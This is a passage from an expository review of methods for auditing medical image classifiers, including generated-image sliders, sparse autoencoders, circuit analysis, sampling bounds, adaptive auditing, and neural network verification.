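The regression in the last row predicts a classifier's logit from the seven feature scores and average colour of real images. Its main weakness is that it can pick a feature that only correlates with the one the classifier uses. This was unlikely in the test because the target feature hardly correlates with the others in the matched pairs, so the regression did as well as the sliders. Features can correlate more strongly in ordinary skin images, and the two methods disagreed on the actual melanoma classifiers. The regression ranked vascular structures first among the seven features for all six main classifiers, whereas the vascular slider raised their logits by only 0.29 on average.

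The 28 matched controls also provide less evidence than 28 independent controls would. The four networks for each feature learned from the same pairs, so the test in effect covers four features with one set of labels and three with the other. The evidence is also weaker because Rahman and colleagues designed the matched controls after the first rule had failed, although they fixed the new rules before seeing the results.

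### Effects in classifiers that had nothing to find

The network trained on shuffled labels had seemed to pass its part of the first test. Its largest response was 0.091, compared with a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers, a ratio of 0.023 against a limit of 0.25. But its logits barely varied on any images, so every response was bound to be small. After the researchers divided each response by the standard deviation of the network's logits on real images, the ratio rose to 0.47, which is above the limit.

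Another 17 networks were trained on shuffled labels, bringing the total to 18, to test what an audit shows when there is no real link between image and diagnosis. Across these 18 networks, 13 percent of the slider results were positive and statistically significant. The rule for the matched controls would have accepted four of the networks as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector.

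Any network that processes images may react slightly when a lesion gets darker. If it reacts the same way to 64 generated images, a statistical test will correctly show a significant effect, even though the effect has nothing to do with melanoma. The test shows only that this network responds to the darkening. To claim that melanoma training produced the response, the auditor needs to compare it with the responses of networks trained without real labels.

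The pigmentation result holds up reasonably well against networks trained on shuffled labels. In standardized units, the pigmentation slider's average effect was 1.01 on the six main melanoma classifiers and 0.23 on the shuffled-label networks, 95 percent of which fell below 0.88. The slider also raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on the same image collection, by an average of 3.12, which multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23. It also raised the logit in six classifiers trained on a second collection, where the effect of the regression slider largely disappeared.

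### Reading the effect of an imperfect slider

The pigmentation slider changed much more than pigmentation. According to the checking network, it raised pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, streaks by 3.2 and blue-whitish veil by 7.2. It still counted as a working slider because no other slider raised pigmentation as much, a test that says nothing about side effects. (Veil is so rare that its standard deviation may be small, so 7.2 may look less dramatic in a picture than it sounds.)

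Suppose one classifier's logit rises by 1 for each standard deviation of pigmentation and doesn't depend on veil, while another's rises by 0.444 for each standard deviation of veil and doesn't depend on pigmentation. The slider raises both logits by 3.2, so an auditor can't tell the classifiers apart from this number alone. The result supports the claim that the classifier responds to the slider's combined changes. It supports a claim about pigmentation only if the auditor can show that the other changes didn't cause the increase.

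Rahman and colleagues tried to separate the contributions by relating the change in each image's logit to the measured changes in the seven features and in colour. They estimate that veil produced only 3 to 18 percent of the pigmentation slider's effect on the six main classifiers. In the 31 images where pigmentation rose more than any other feature, the slider still raised the melanoma logit in all six classifiers. Pigmentation therefore probably matters, but the slider's total effect overstates its share, because colour contributed about as much as pigmentation did.

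A slider's side effects can also hide a cue. The vascular slider had hardly any effect overall, but the researchers estimate that the vascular change added 0.40 to 1.25 to the logit, while accompanying decreases in other features subtracted 0.12 to 0.77. An auditor who concluded from the small total that the classifiers ignore blood vessels would probably have been wrong. Unless a slider changes only one feature, an effect near zero is weak evidence that a classifier ignores that feature.

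### Altered images without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using one opaque network to explain another. If a generated image changes the diagnosis, the auditor may not know whether the change reflects the classifier's rule or the generator's biases. Their method takes the new pixel values from existing images that the classifier labels as diseased.

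The program first covers different combinations of regions in each diseased image to find a small set of pixels that is enough for the diagnosis and without which the diagnosis changes. Given a new image that the classifier calls healthy, it finds the most similar diseased image and looks up that image's pixel set. It places a small rectangle over the same spot in the healthy image and moves the brightness or colour values inside it, step by step, towards those of the diseased pixels. If the label doesn't flip, it tries a larger rectangle. Once these pixel sets have been found, the procedure involves no randomness, and an auditor can confine the changes to a chosen part of the image.

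Kelly and colleagues deliberately gave up clinical realism in their altered images. If a small patch that looks nothing like a tumour makes a classifier report one, they treat that as a finding about the classifier. They count an attempt as successful only if the classifier's label changes and the altered copy stays within a set LPIPS distance of the original. Under fairly strict limits, the method succeeded on 85 percent of brain scans and 67 percent of skin images, more than the two generators they compared it with. The generators outperformed it on skin images when the limits were looser.

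One of those generators was GANterfactual, which Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) introduced to explain classifiers to people without medical training. It turned different originals into nearly identical pictures, which suggests that it had learned one change that flips the classifier's output and applied it to every image. This supports the concern about generators' tendencies, although Kelly and colleagues trained both generators with default settings.

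Whether an audit needs realistic images depends on the claim being tested. An unrealistic patch that flips the label can disprove a worst-case claim that covers such patches, but it provides little information about the error rate on patients' scans. The method carries over pixel values but not their arrangement, so it is better suited to finding that a classifier responds to a bright spot than to testing a pattern such as an atypical pigment network. It also depends on the reference images, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge.

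### Properties that nobody proposes

These audits can test only the properties that a person or a program proposes. Rahman and colleagues' sliders cover seven features from a medical checklist, and a classifier could respond sensibly to all seven while also relying on a ruler in the photograph. DeGrave and colleagues didn't use a fixed list, but their method could find a cue only if the generators could draw it and the dermatologists could notice and describe it. The original version of their generator couldn't reproduce individual hairs, so it would have been a poor tool for discovering that hair affects a diagnosis.

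Networks may use cues that people have no name for. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) discusses evidence that medical networks use "AI-specific" attributes that people find hard to recognize. For example, networks can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but the visual features that researchers designed to explain this accounted for only part of the networks' accuracy.

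In the melanoma study, the measured changes in the seven features and in colour explained only 10 to 29 percent of the variation in the classifiers' responses to the sliders. The estimate used a simple weighted sum, which may account for some of the unexplained variation. The rest may come from unmeasured changes in the generated images.

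## How much of a network the explanations cover

To find cues that nobody has named, an auditor can try to trace the computation inside the network. A circuit is a group of units, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out a recognizable step such as detecting a curve. A correct explanation of every circuit in a network would include any shortcut, so it could support a claim that the network uses none. So far, researchers have explained only small parts of image classifiers this thoroughly.

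### The curve detectors in InceptionV1

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), one of the most detailed studies of a circuit, covers just ten units in one layer of InceptionV1. Each unit responds to curves, most strongly at a particular orientation. The researchers expected the work to take a week, but it took months. For one unit, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they had activated it. The team also drew artificial curves and varied their angle, radius and colour. Some of these drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images.

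When the unit responded strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve, but the unit was active in only 11 percent of cases, and usually weakly. To compare rare strong responses with common weak ones, the researchers multiplied each activation by its frequency, so that an activation of 10 in 1 percent of cases counts as much as an activation of 1 in 10 percent. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the unit's output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45 percent to labelling errors and noisy images. They have some evidence, since many images that Cammarata had not classed as curves turned out to contain faint ones, but they didn't measure how much of the remainder this explains.

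*Curve Circuits* (2021) describes how Cammarata and colleagues then rebuilt the circuit, setting a network's weights by hand to follow the algorithm they had inferred from InceptionV1. Its curve units responded to artificial curves approximately as InceptionV1's did, across a range of sizes and orientations. According to Nanda's *An extremely opinionated annotated list of my favourite mechanistic interpretability papers*, the researchers also put the hand-written units into the original circuit and compared its performance. Rebuilding a circuit is a much harder test than labelling its units, because a mistaken account of the algorithm would be unlikely to reproduce the units' behaviour.

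InceptionV1 has roughly 7,000 units, so the ten curve detectors make up about 0.14 percent of them. The rebuilt circuit also includes several hundred units in earlier layers. But even a complete account of all 1,056 units in the first five layers would cover only about 15 percent of the network, and researchers have inspected many of those units for only a few minutes.

Cammarata and colleagues reply that such effort isn't necessary for every unit, because a researcher can usually recognize the main function of a group of units at a glance. That may be enough for a general picture of the network. But a claim that the network lacks something also depends on the units' secondary functions, which a researcher can't rule out at a glance.

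### Why reading units one at a time falls short

Many units have no single main function. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about research on InceptionV1, mentions units that respond to both cars and dogs. Researchers call such units polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a network representing more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space.

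Suppose two units represent three features. Striped fur moves their activations in the direction (0.87, 0.5), car windows in the direction (−0.87, 0.5), and a photographer's tag in the direction (0, −1). The second unit responds equally to fur and windows, so an auditor who looked at its top images would find an odd mixture. The tag doesn't affect the first unit and lowers the activation of the second, so it would not put an image among the top images of either. The network could still use the tag, because later layers can detect a strongly negative activation in the second unit. (Many layers of a vision transformer allow negative activations.)

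Even the curve study missed some features for this reason. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed gaps in the orientations that the ten units covered, and partly attributed them to other units that respond to two orientations at once. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found more curve detectors that fill gaps but are not apparent in any single unit. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into features with clearer meanings.

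Another approach is to look for the circuit a network uses to recognize one category of image. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that circuits for different categories overlapped by anywhere from less than 1 percent to more than 99 percent. The researchers suspect that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. If they are right, a circuit that recognizes dogs in isolation may behave differently inside the full network, where other pathways can suppress it. An auditor who had explained only the dog circuit couldn't predict when that would happen.

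### Testing a feature by changing it

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. Unlike CLIP, DINOv2 learned from images without captions. In CLIP, they found a feature that responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag.

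The search for a Brazil feature in DINOv2 shows how easily a person can mislabel a feature. One candidate responded to the pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. If the researchers had tested only the pictures of Brazil, they might have concluded that DINOv2 also had a Brazil feature.

Similar-looking top images don't show that a feature affects the output, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. Stevens and colleagues test this by editing the activations. If x is the original activation vector and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, the error is e = x − x̂. They change one feature, compute the new reconstruction x̂′, and add the error back:

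x′ = x̂′ + e.

This changes only the chosen feature's contribution. If a feature with direction d has a value of 4, setting it to zero gives x′ = x − 4d, and the rest of the network processes x′ as usual.

Suppressing a "blue feathers" feature changed the predicted label for a photograph of a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed the label for a tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. In a task that labels each part of a scene, removing a "sand" feature changed the label of a beach to "earth" or "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged. Suppressing a "car" feature also removed a van, so that feature was less specific than its name.

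These edits are good evidence that some features affect the classifier's predictions for the images shown. But Stevens and colleagues chose the examples by exploring the features by hand, and they don't report how often such an edit has the predicted effect. To claim that a classifier generally uses blue feathers to identify blue jays, an auditor would have to repeat the edit on a random sample of blue jay photographs.

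### What the reconstruction leaves out

Adding the error back keeps the rest of the network working normally, but a successful edit then gives no information about how much the network relies on the error. The error contains everything in the layer that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, which could include a shortcut.

Researchers often measure the error with R², the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for. Chiaburu and colleagues tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection, and R² ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. Even at these values, the reconstruction can miss a feature that has a large effect on the label, because that feature may account for very little of the variation.

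Suppose a layer of the X-ray network has 101 independent coordinates. A hundred of them have a variance of 1, and the last is T, which equals 1 when the hospital tag is present. If 1 percent of the X-rays carry the tag, the variance of T is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. An autoencoder that reproduces the other hundred coordinates perfectly and ignores T would have

R² = 1 − 0.01/100.01 ≈ 0.9999.

The tag would still add 3 to the pneumonia logit on every X-ray that has one.

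A better test is to replace the activations with the reconstruction, leaving out the error, and measure how accurately the network classifies images. Suppose it labels 80 percent of test images correctly with the full activations and 76 percent with the reconstruction. A developer could report that the explained part "recovers 95 percent of the accuracy" (76/80 = 0.95), but this would not mean that the features explain 95 percent of the network's decisions.

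The drop of 4 percentage points is a net figure. The network may have lost 400 correct answers and gained none, or lost 900 and gained 500. Anywhere from 400 to 4,400 images could have changed label. The maximum occurs if the reconstruction corrects all 2,000 original errors and makes 2,400 new ones. The auditor doesn't know what the unexplained part does on any of these images. It might contribute many small corrections, or it might contain a rule that matters for one type of patient.

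Even a reconstruction that scored the full 80 percent could leave out a dangerous rule, because a backdoor whose trigger appears in one of the 10,000 images can change the accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Comparing the labels image by image is more informative than comparing the two accuracies, because every disagreement identifies an image on which the unexplained part of the network changed the result. The auditor could then look for what those images have in common. But this works only if the test collection contains the trigger, so without a proof that limits the effect of the unexplained part, a claim that the network has no such rule still has no support.

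### Having programs describe the features

Someone also has to work out what thousands of features mean. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted an automated method developed for language models. It divides each image into a grid of 16 patches, and a captioning model describes each one. A language model receives the captions for five images that strongly activate a feature, along with the activation of each patch, and proposes a description of the feature, such as "branches". It then uses the description to predict the activations for ten more images, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

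The average score, on which 1 would be perfect, ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations. The autoencoder with the lowest average score had a reconstruction R² of 0.95, so a good reconstruction didn't guarantee good descriptions. The researchers scored only 200 selected features per autoencoder, so even a high average would have covered a small part of a dictionary of thousands.

Low scores don't necessarily mean that the features are meaningless. The captions leave out visual detail, such as a faint grain in an X-ray, which might never be mentioned, and many of the resulting descriptions were generic. Shuffling the captions reduced the average score in one set-up from 0.35 to about zero, so they do carry information. The researchers also gave people the task for two features, on which the program scored 0.66 and 0.88 and the participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. The program's scores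 for individual images correlated at 0.62 with the human scores, but with only 14 usable images, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

Chiaburu and colleagues also scored how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. This score did not correlate strongly with the description score, so an auditor who wanted the most interpretable autoencoder would choose a different one depending on the measure.

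Some programs, such as MAIA, which MIT researchers introduced in 2024, can run their own experiments. MAIA gives a vision-language model tools to generate and edit images and measure how a unit responds to them. To test whether a unit detects bow ties, for example, the agent can remove the tie from a photograph and check whether the activation falls. This makes its description more trustworthy than one based only on the images that most activate the unit. However, the agent tests only the hypotheses it generates, and if it accepts a plausible description too quickly, it may never test for a second function.

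### Standards for judging an explanation

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a neural network produces one behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared.

Activation patching, a common way to find circuits, can easily produce such disagreements. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one unit's activation from the first run into the second, and measures the change in the output. Suppose two units in the X-ray network both equal 1 when the tag is present and 0 otherwise, and the network adds 3 × max(u₁, u₂) to the pneumonia logit. Copying either unit's activation from a tagged X-ray into an untagged one raises the logit by 3, which suggests that each unit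 carries information about the tag. But setting either unit to 0 on a tagged X-ray doesn't change the logit, because the other still equals 1. Two researchers could therefore both measure correctly, yet one could report that both units matter and the other that neither does.

Lan and colleagues discuss a further check, that every part of a proposed circuit should be necessary. If F measures the mismatch between a circuit C and the full network M on a dataset D, removing any component k should make the match worse:

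F_D(M, C without k) > F_D(M, C) for every k in C.

This condition can reveal unnecessary parts of an explanation, but not missing ones. A circuit that computes only the lung evidence L could meet the condition even though the network also uses the tag. To find the omission, the auditor has to examine the mismatch itself on data that include tagged X-rays.

Suggested guidelines include testing explanations on random samples instead of chosen examples, applying the method to random networks as a control, and confirming correlations by intervention. For sparse autoencoders, the guidelines also include checking how often a feature stays inactive when its concept is present. If a "tag" feature stays inactive on a tenth of the tagged X-rays, an auditor who suppresses it to measure its effect would underestimate how much the network relies on the tag.

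Lan and colleagues also propose a public platform where researchers could collect replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn them into standards. The proposal draws on precedents from other fields, such as reporting rules for gene-expression experiments, but nobody has yet shown that it would work for interpretability. They also warn that passing a checklist could give a false sense of rigour.

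### Building a model that needs less explaining

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and build models that people can understand directly. An explanation that agreed with the black box on every input could replace it. If the explanation disagrees on some inputs, it is wrong about the model there, and a doctor who relies on it may not know which inputs those are. Rudin also disputed the assumption that an interpretable model has to be less accurate.

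In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first scores an image for named concepts, such as "white patch in the lung", and a simpler step then calculates the label from those scores alone. A doctor can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see how the label changes. Stevens and colleagues point out that such designs normally require retraining, which limits their use for an existing network. Other researchers, however, have found ways to convert trained networks.

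The main objection is that a concept's score can leak information about something other than the concept. Suppose a score above 0.5 means that a white patch is present, and the model calculates the pneumonia logit as 20 × (score − 0.3), predicting pneumonia when the result is positive. On healthy lungs, the network gives a score of 0.20 if the X-ray has no hospital tag and 0.35 if it has one. Both scores correctly mean "no patch", so a test of the concept's accuracy would find no error. But the logit is −2 without the tag and 1 with it, so the model predicts pneumonia for the healthy lungs when the tag is present.

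| Healthy lungs | Concept score | Reading | Pneumonia logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tag | 0.20 | No patch | −2 | No pneumonia |
| With the tag | 0.35 | No patch | 1 | Pneumonia |

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would close this leak, because both X-rays would then get a logit of −6, but it would also discard legitimate information about how clearly a patch is visible. Rounding wouldn't help if the tag pushed the concept score above 0.5, because the score would then round to 1 for a patch that wasn't there. The bottleneck shows how the model gets from concepts to a label, but the network that scores the concepts still needs an audit.

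Prototype models, such as the one in Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound study, also leave part of the network unexplained. The matches they display come from the model's own calculation, but they don't show why the neural network scored two image patches as similar. Patches that look alike to a doctor may match because of the scanner's grain.

These objections don't refute Rudin's argument. A bottleneck with rounded scores gives the auditor a short list of quantities that all the evidence must pass through, and an ordinary network has no comparable list. But an interpretable last step doesn't make the whole model interpretable.

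### A narrow guarantee in a radiology system

*MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026) presents a research prototype that applies a similar restriction to written reports. A classifier assigns probabilities to 14 possible findings on a chest X-ray, and Grad-CAM links each positive finding to a region. A language model then writes a report from the labels, probabilities and regions, without ever receiving the image.

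The design provides a complete list of the evidence behind the report, so a reader or a simple program can check every finding against the classifier's probabilities, even if the heatmap is unfaithful. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy say the report can assert only findings that the classifier made, but this is slightly too strong, since a language model can invent a finding without seeing an image.

An explanation of one finding in a generated report doesn't cover the rest of the text. One report from the online version of MIRROR, in which a single model reads the image, gave a normal ratio of heart width to chest width, although no part of the system had measured it. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy warn that a reader who has verified one finding may be more inclined to trust an invented detail beside it. The version that keeps the language model from reading the image could make the same kind of mistake,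 because nothing in its design limits how the language model elaborates on a finding.

Nagarajan and Venkatapathy say that they have no rebuttal to Rudin and that an inherently interpretable classifier would be a stronger answer. They describe their approach as a retreat from explanation to auditability. They did not test whether the heatmaps are faithful or whether the reports help radiologists.

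The classifier's results show how little the guarantee covers. The researchers trained it briefly on 7,200 low-resolution images and tested it on 12,000. It ranked images better than chance for all 14 findings, but at the standard threshold of 0.5 it did not report 11 of them in any image. One of the 11 was pneumonia, which was present in about 130 test images. A report that listed pneumonia as absent in all of them would have matched the classifier's output.

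## Guarantees from sampling and from formal proof

Counting outputs, without looking inside the model, was enough to show that MIRROR's classifier never reported pneumonia at the standard threshold. A count can support a claim about an error rate, with a known margin of uncertainty, and a formal proof can support a claim about every input in a set. Both depend on assumptions that the auditor has to state.

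### What a random sample can guarantee

Suppose an auditor runs a classifier on n randomly chosen images and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 images, the bound is 0.1 percent. If only 30 of the 3,000 come from patients with a pacemaker, the bound for those patients is 9.5 percent. An auditor who wants bounds for 20 such subgroups to all hold at once with 95 percent confidence can allow each bound a 0.25 percent chance of being wrong. Each bound is then roughly 6/n, and the exact value for a subgroup of 30 is 18 percent.

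Real classifiers make errors, so the auditor usually has to allow for some. To support the claim that a classifier mislabels at most 5 percent of a hospital's patients, an auditor with 1,000 random X-rays can accept no more than 38 errors. An observed rate of 4.5 percent would not be enough, because a classifier with a true rate above 5 percent could too easily produce it by chance.

A fault that affects 1 image in 10,000 will be absent from a random sample of 3,000 about 74 percent of the time (0.9999 to the power of 3,000). The bound of 0.1 percent would still be correct, because the fault's rate is only 0.01 percent. The auditor would need about 30,000 images to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected image. A sample of any size will miss a backdoor if the trigger appears only when an attacker puts it there.

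These calculations assume that the test images are independent random draws from the population in which the hospital will use the classifier. Ten X-rays of one patient provide less evidence than X-rays of ten patients. A sample from the company's two original hospitals gives no bound for a third hospital, where there are no metal tags. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network scored lower at an outside hospital system than on patients from its two training sources. A larger sample from those sources would only have measured the higher score more precisely.

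### Choosing the images during the audit

An auditor who suspects that a classifier fails on portable X-rays would rather pay a radiologist to label those images than a random sample. The auditor may also want to stop as soon as the results look bad. Both choices invalidate ordinary statistical tests. Someone who recalculates a p-value after every image and stops when it falls below 0.05 will eventually reject even a sound model.

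Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, propose a test that allows both. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a stated share of the population and on which the model's accuracy is below a threshold q. The auditor tries to refute the hypothesis that the model has no failure mode. At each step, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a random image from it and checks the model's answer. A running score starts at 1. If r is a lower accuracy that the auditor bets on, the score is multiplied by

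r/q after a correct answer, and (1 − r)/(1 − q) after a wrong one.

With q = 0.85 and r = 0.60, a correct answer multiplies the score by about 0.71 and an error multiplies it by about 2.67. Five errors in ten images bring it to about 23.6. If the model's accuracy on a subgroup is exactly 85 percent, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 0.71 + 0.15 × 2.67 = 1, and at higher accuracy it is below 1. A sound model's score therefore can't grow on average, whichever subgroups the auditor picks. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the auditor can stop and reject a model when its score reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent.

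Passing a model is harder than failing one. The auditor sets a budget of m images, and the test for a pass starts from the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will have settled on a failure mode by the m-th image. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reject this hypothesis before the m-th image more often than its permitted false-alarm rate. Even after m images, a pass shows only that this strategy did not find a failure mode. In their simulations, strategies fixed in advance often passed models that had failure modes. A pass approaches a guarantee for the whole model only if the strategy is certain to eventually find a failing subgroup if one exists, and the budget keeps growing.

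One of the tests used CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The auditing program had no access to the species names. It started with 20 random images, then used features from a pretrained network to learn where errors were likely, with a budget m of 40 and a maximum of 250 images. Zhou and colleagues report trends similar to those in their main experiments, where adaptive strategies found failure modes much more often than fixed ones. However, they simulated the classifier's errors by assigning each species an accuracy, with the lowest values for 18 species of black birds. The test therefore shows that the statistics work on image data, but it does not show that the program can find a real classifier's faults.

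The definition of a failure mode is also stricter than it looks. Because a real classifier always gives the same image the same label, an auditor could in principle put all its errors into one subgroup and add correctly labelled images until the subgroup made up 5 percent of the population. With q = 0.85, this subgroup would count as a failure mode if the overall error rate exceeded 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75 percent, as it does for almost every medical classifier. The claim becomes more useful if the auditor restricts it to subgroups that someone can describe before seeing the errors, such as patients from one site.

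Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, audit fairness by measuring the largest difference between any two groups' average outputs. This measure needs no correct labels, but without them it can't distinguish bias from a real difference in how common a disease is. Their algorithm selects queries from a pool of unlabelled cases and learns a function that compares the groups, without reconstructing the model. One version tolerates a model owner who falsifies some answers to hide a disparity, as long as the probability of falsification is below one half.

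The number of queries it needs depends on how complex the possible comparisons are. If DS is their measure of this complexity, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure, the upper bound is at most of the order of

(DS + log(4/δ))/ε.

For DS = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 2,100 queries, ignoring constant factors. The lower bound also grows with DS, which could be enormous for a deep network. Estimating the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 770 random images from each group, however complex the network is. Ajarra and Busu object that such direct estimates don't show which regions of the data drive the difference. An auditor who wants to know that may have reason to make the extra queries.

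### Simulating the next clinic

A developer often has no images from the clinics that will use a classifier, so an auditor may have to imitate such images. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI models*, built a program, ModelAuditor, to do this. The user answers a language model's questions about where the classifier will be used, and the model then selects from 22 kinds of alteration, such as changes in brightness, zoom, blur and image compression. The program applies them to a sample of labelled images, by default 10 percent of the dataset, and measures how the classifier's performance changes. An audit takes less than ten minutes on a laptop and costs under 50 cents.

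They tried it on the SIIM-ISIC melanoma classifier, one of the five that DeGrave and colleagues audited with generated images. Modest changes in brightness lowered its sensitivity, the share of melanomas it detects, from 0.59 to 0.47. It also did worse when the lesion was small in the picture. On photographs from a separate collection, with uneven lighting and lesions away from the centre, its AUC fell by more than 15 percent. This is consistent with the simulated results, but the collections differ in too many ways to show which difference caused the drop.

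The program's written report also needs checking. It concluded that the classifier would miss "every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means the classifier missed 53 percent. Even on the unaltered images, it missed 41 percent.

Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that no list of simulated changes can be complete, and they recommend continued monitoring after deployment. Their simulations measure how often a classifier fails on images with a given brightness change. To turn this into an error rate for a particular clinic, an auditor would also need to know how often such a change occurs there.

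### Proving that small changes can't alter the label

A proof can cover inputs that no sample would include. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that no small change to an image alters its label. If c is the correct label for image x, a classifier f is locally robust at x when

f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0

for every other label j and every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε. With ε = 2/255, each colour value can move by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

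A computer can't try every such image, but it can calculate with ranges. For example, if a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. A method called bound propagation passes such ranges through the network layer by layer. If the final range for the correct logit minus each other logit contains only positive numbers, the classifier is robust at that image.

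The final ranges always contain the true outputs but can be much too wide. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(u), where u lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent and returns a range from −0.4 (0.3 − 0.7) to 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3). Errors like this accumulate over many layers, so the program may fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

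Better methods record how each unit depends on earlier ones. In this example, u is always positive, so both units equal u and their difference is exactly zero. If u can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the program has to enclose the bend in ReLU between two straight lines, for example u/2 below and (u + 1)/2 above. The range for the difference is then −0.5 to 0.5, compared with −1 to 1 for interval arithmetic. Branch and bound can remove the remaining error by splitting the problem into one case where u is negative and another where it is positive, each of which gives exactly zero. The number of cases can double with every unit that needs splitting, so 30 such units could require about a billion cases.

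### How large a network the verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verification programs in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the program has to prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 participating teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 sets in the main track.

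The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Many of the problems concern small networks for tasks such as avoiding aircraft collisions or classifying sentences, so α,β-CROWN's 94 percent success rate is weak evidence of how well it works on image classifiers.

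On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs with 100 labels, the winner solved 160 of 200 problems. The winner's developers had proposed these problems and left out those that CROWN, a simpler method, could already prove. The networks in these problems have 2.5 to 3.8 million weights and take images of 32 by 32 pixels. The ResNet-50 that Kuhn and Buettner describe as popular in biomedical imaging has 25.6 million weights and, in their experiments, took images with 49 times as many pixels. The two vision transformers in the competition have fewer than 80,000 weights each and label about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The largest image classifier, VGG-16, has 138 million weights, but it appears in only 18 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change.

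Developers can make proofs easier by training a network to have tight bounds. The table shows results for three networks trained this way, each tested on 10,000 images with α,β-CROWN.

| Images and permitted change | Correct on the original image | Correct, with a proof of robustness | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
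| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The training lowers accuracy considerably. One of the ordinary networks in Carter and colleagues' study classified 92.5 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The 66.0 percent figure also combines proof with sampling. Each proof concerns one test image, and the share of new images that would have such a proof is an estimate, with a margin of about 0.9 percentage points. The estimate holds only for images from the same source.

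Verification programs can also be wrong. The competition organizers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late programming error. These counts may be too low, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems, and a false claim of proof goes unnoticed if no other program finds a counterexample. The competition therefore includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the organizers eventually want programs to supply proofs that other software can check.

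### Robustness by majority vote

Randomized smoothing works on much larger networks because it needs only their outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, run the classifier on all of them and return the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives the winning label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, no change smaller than

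R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

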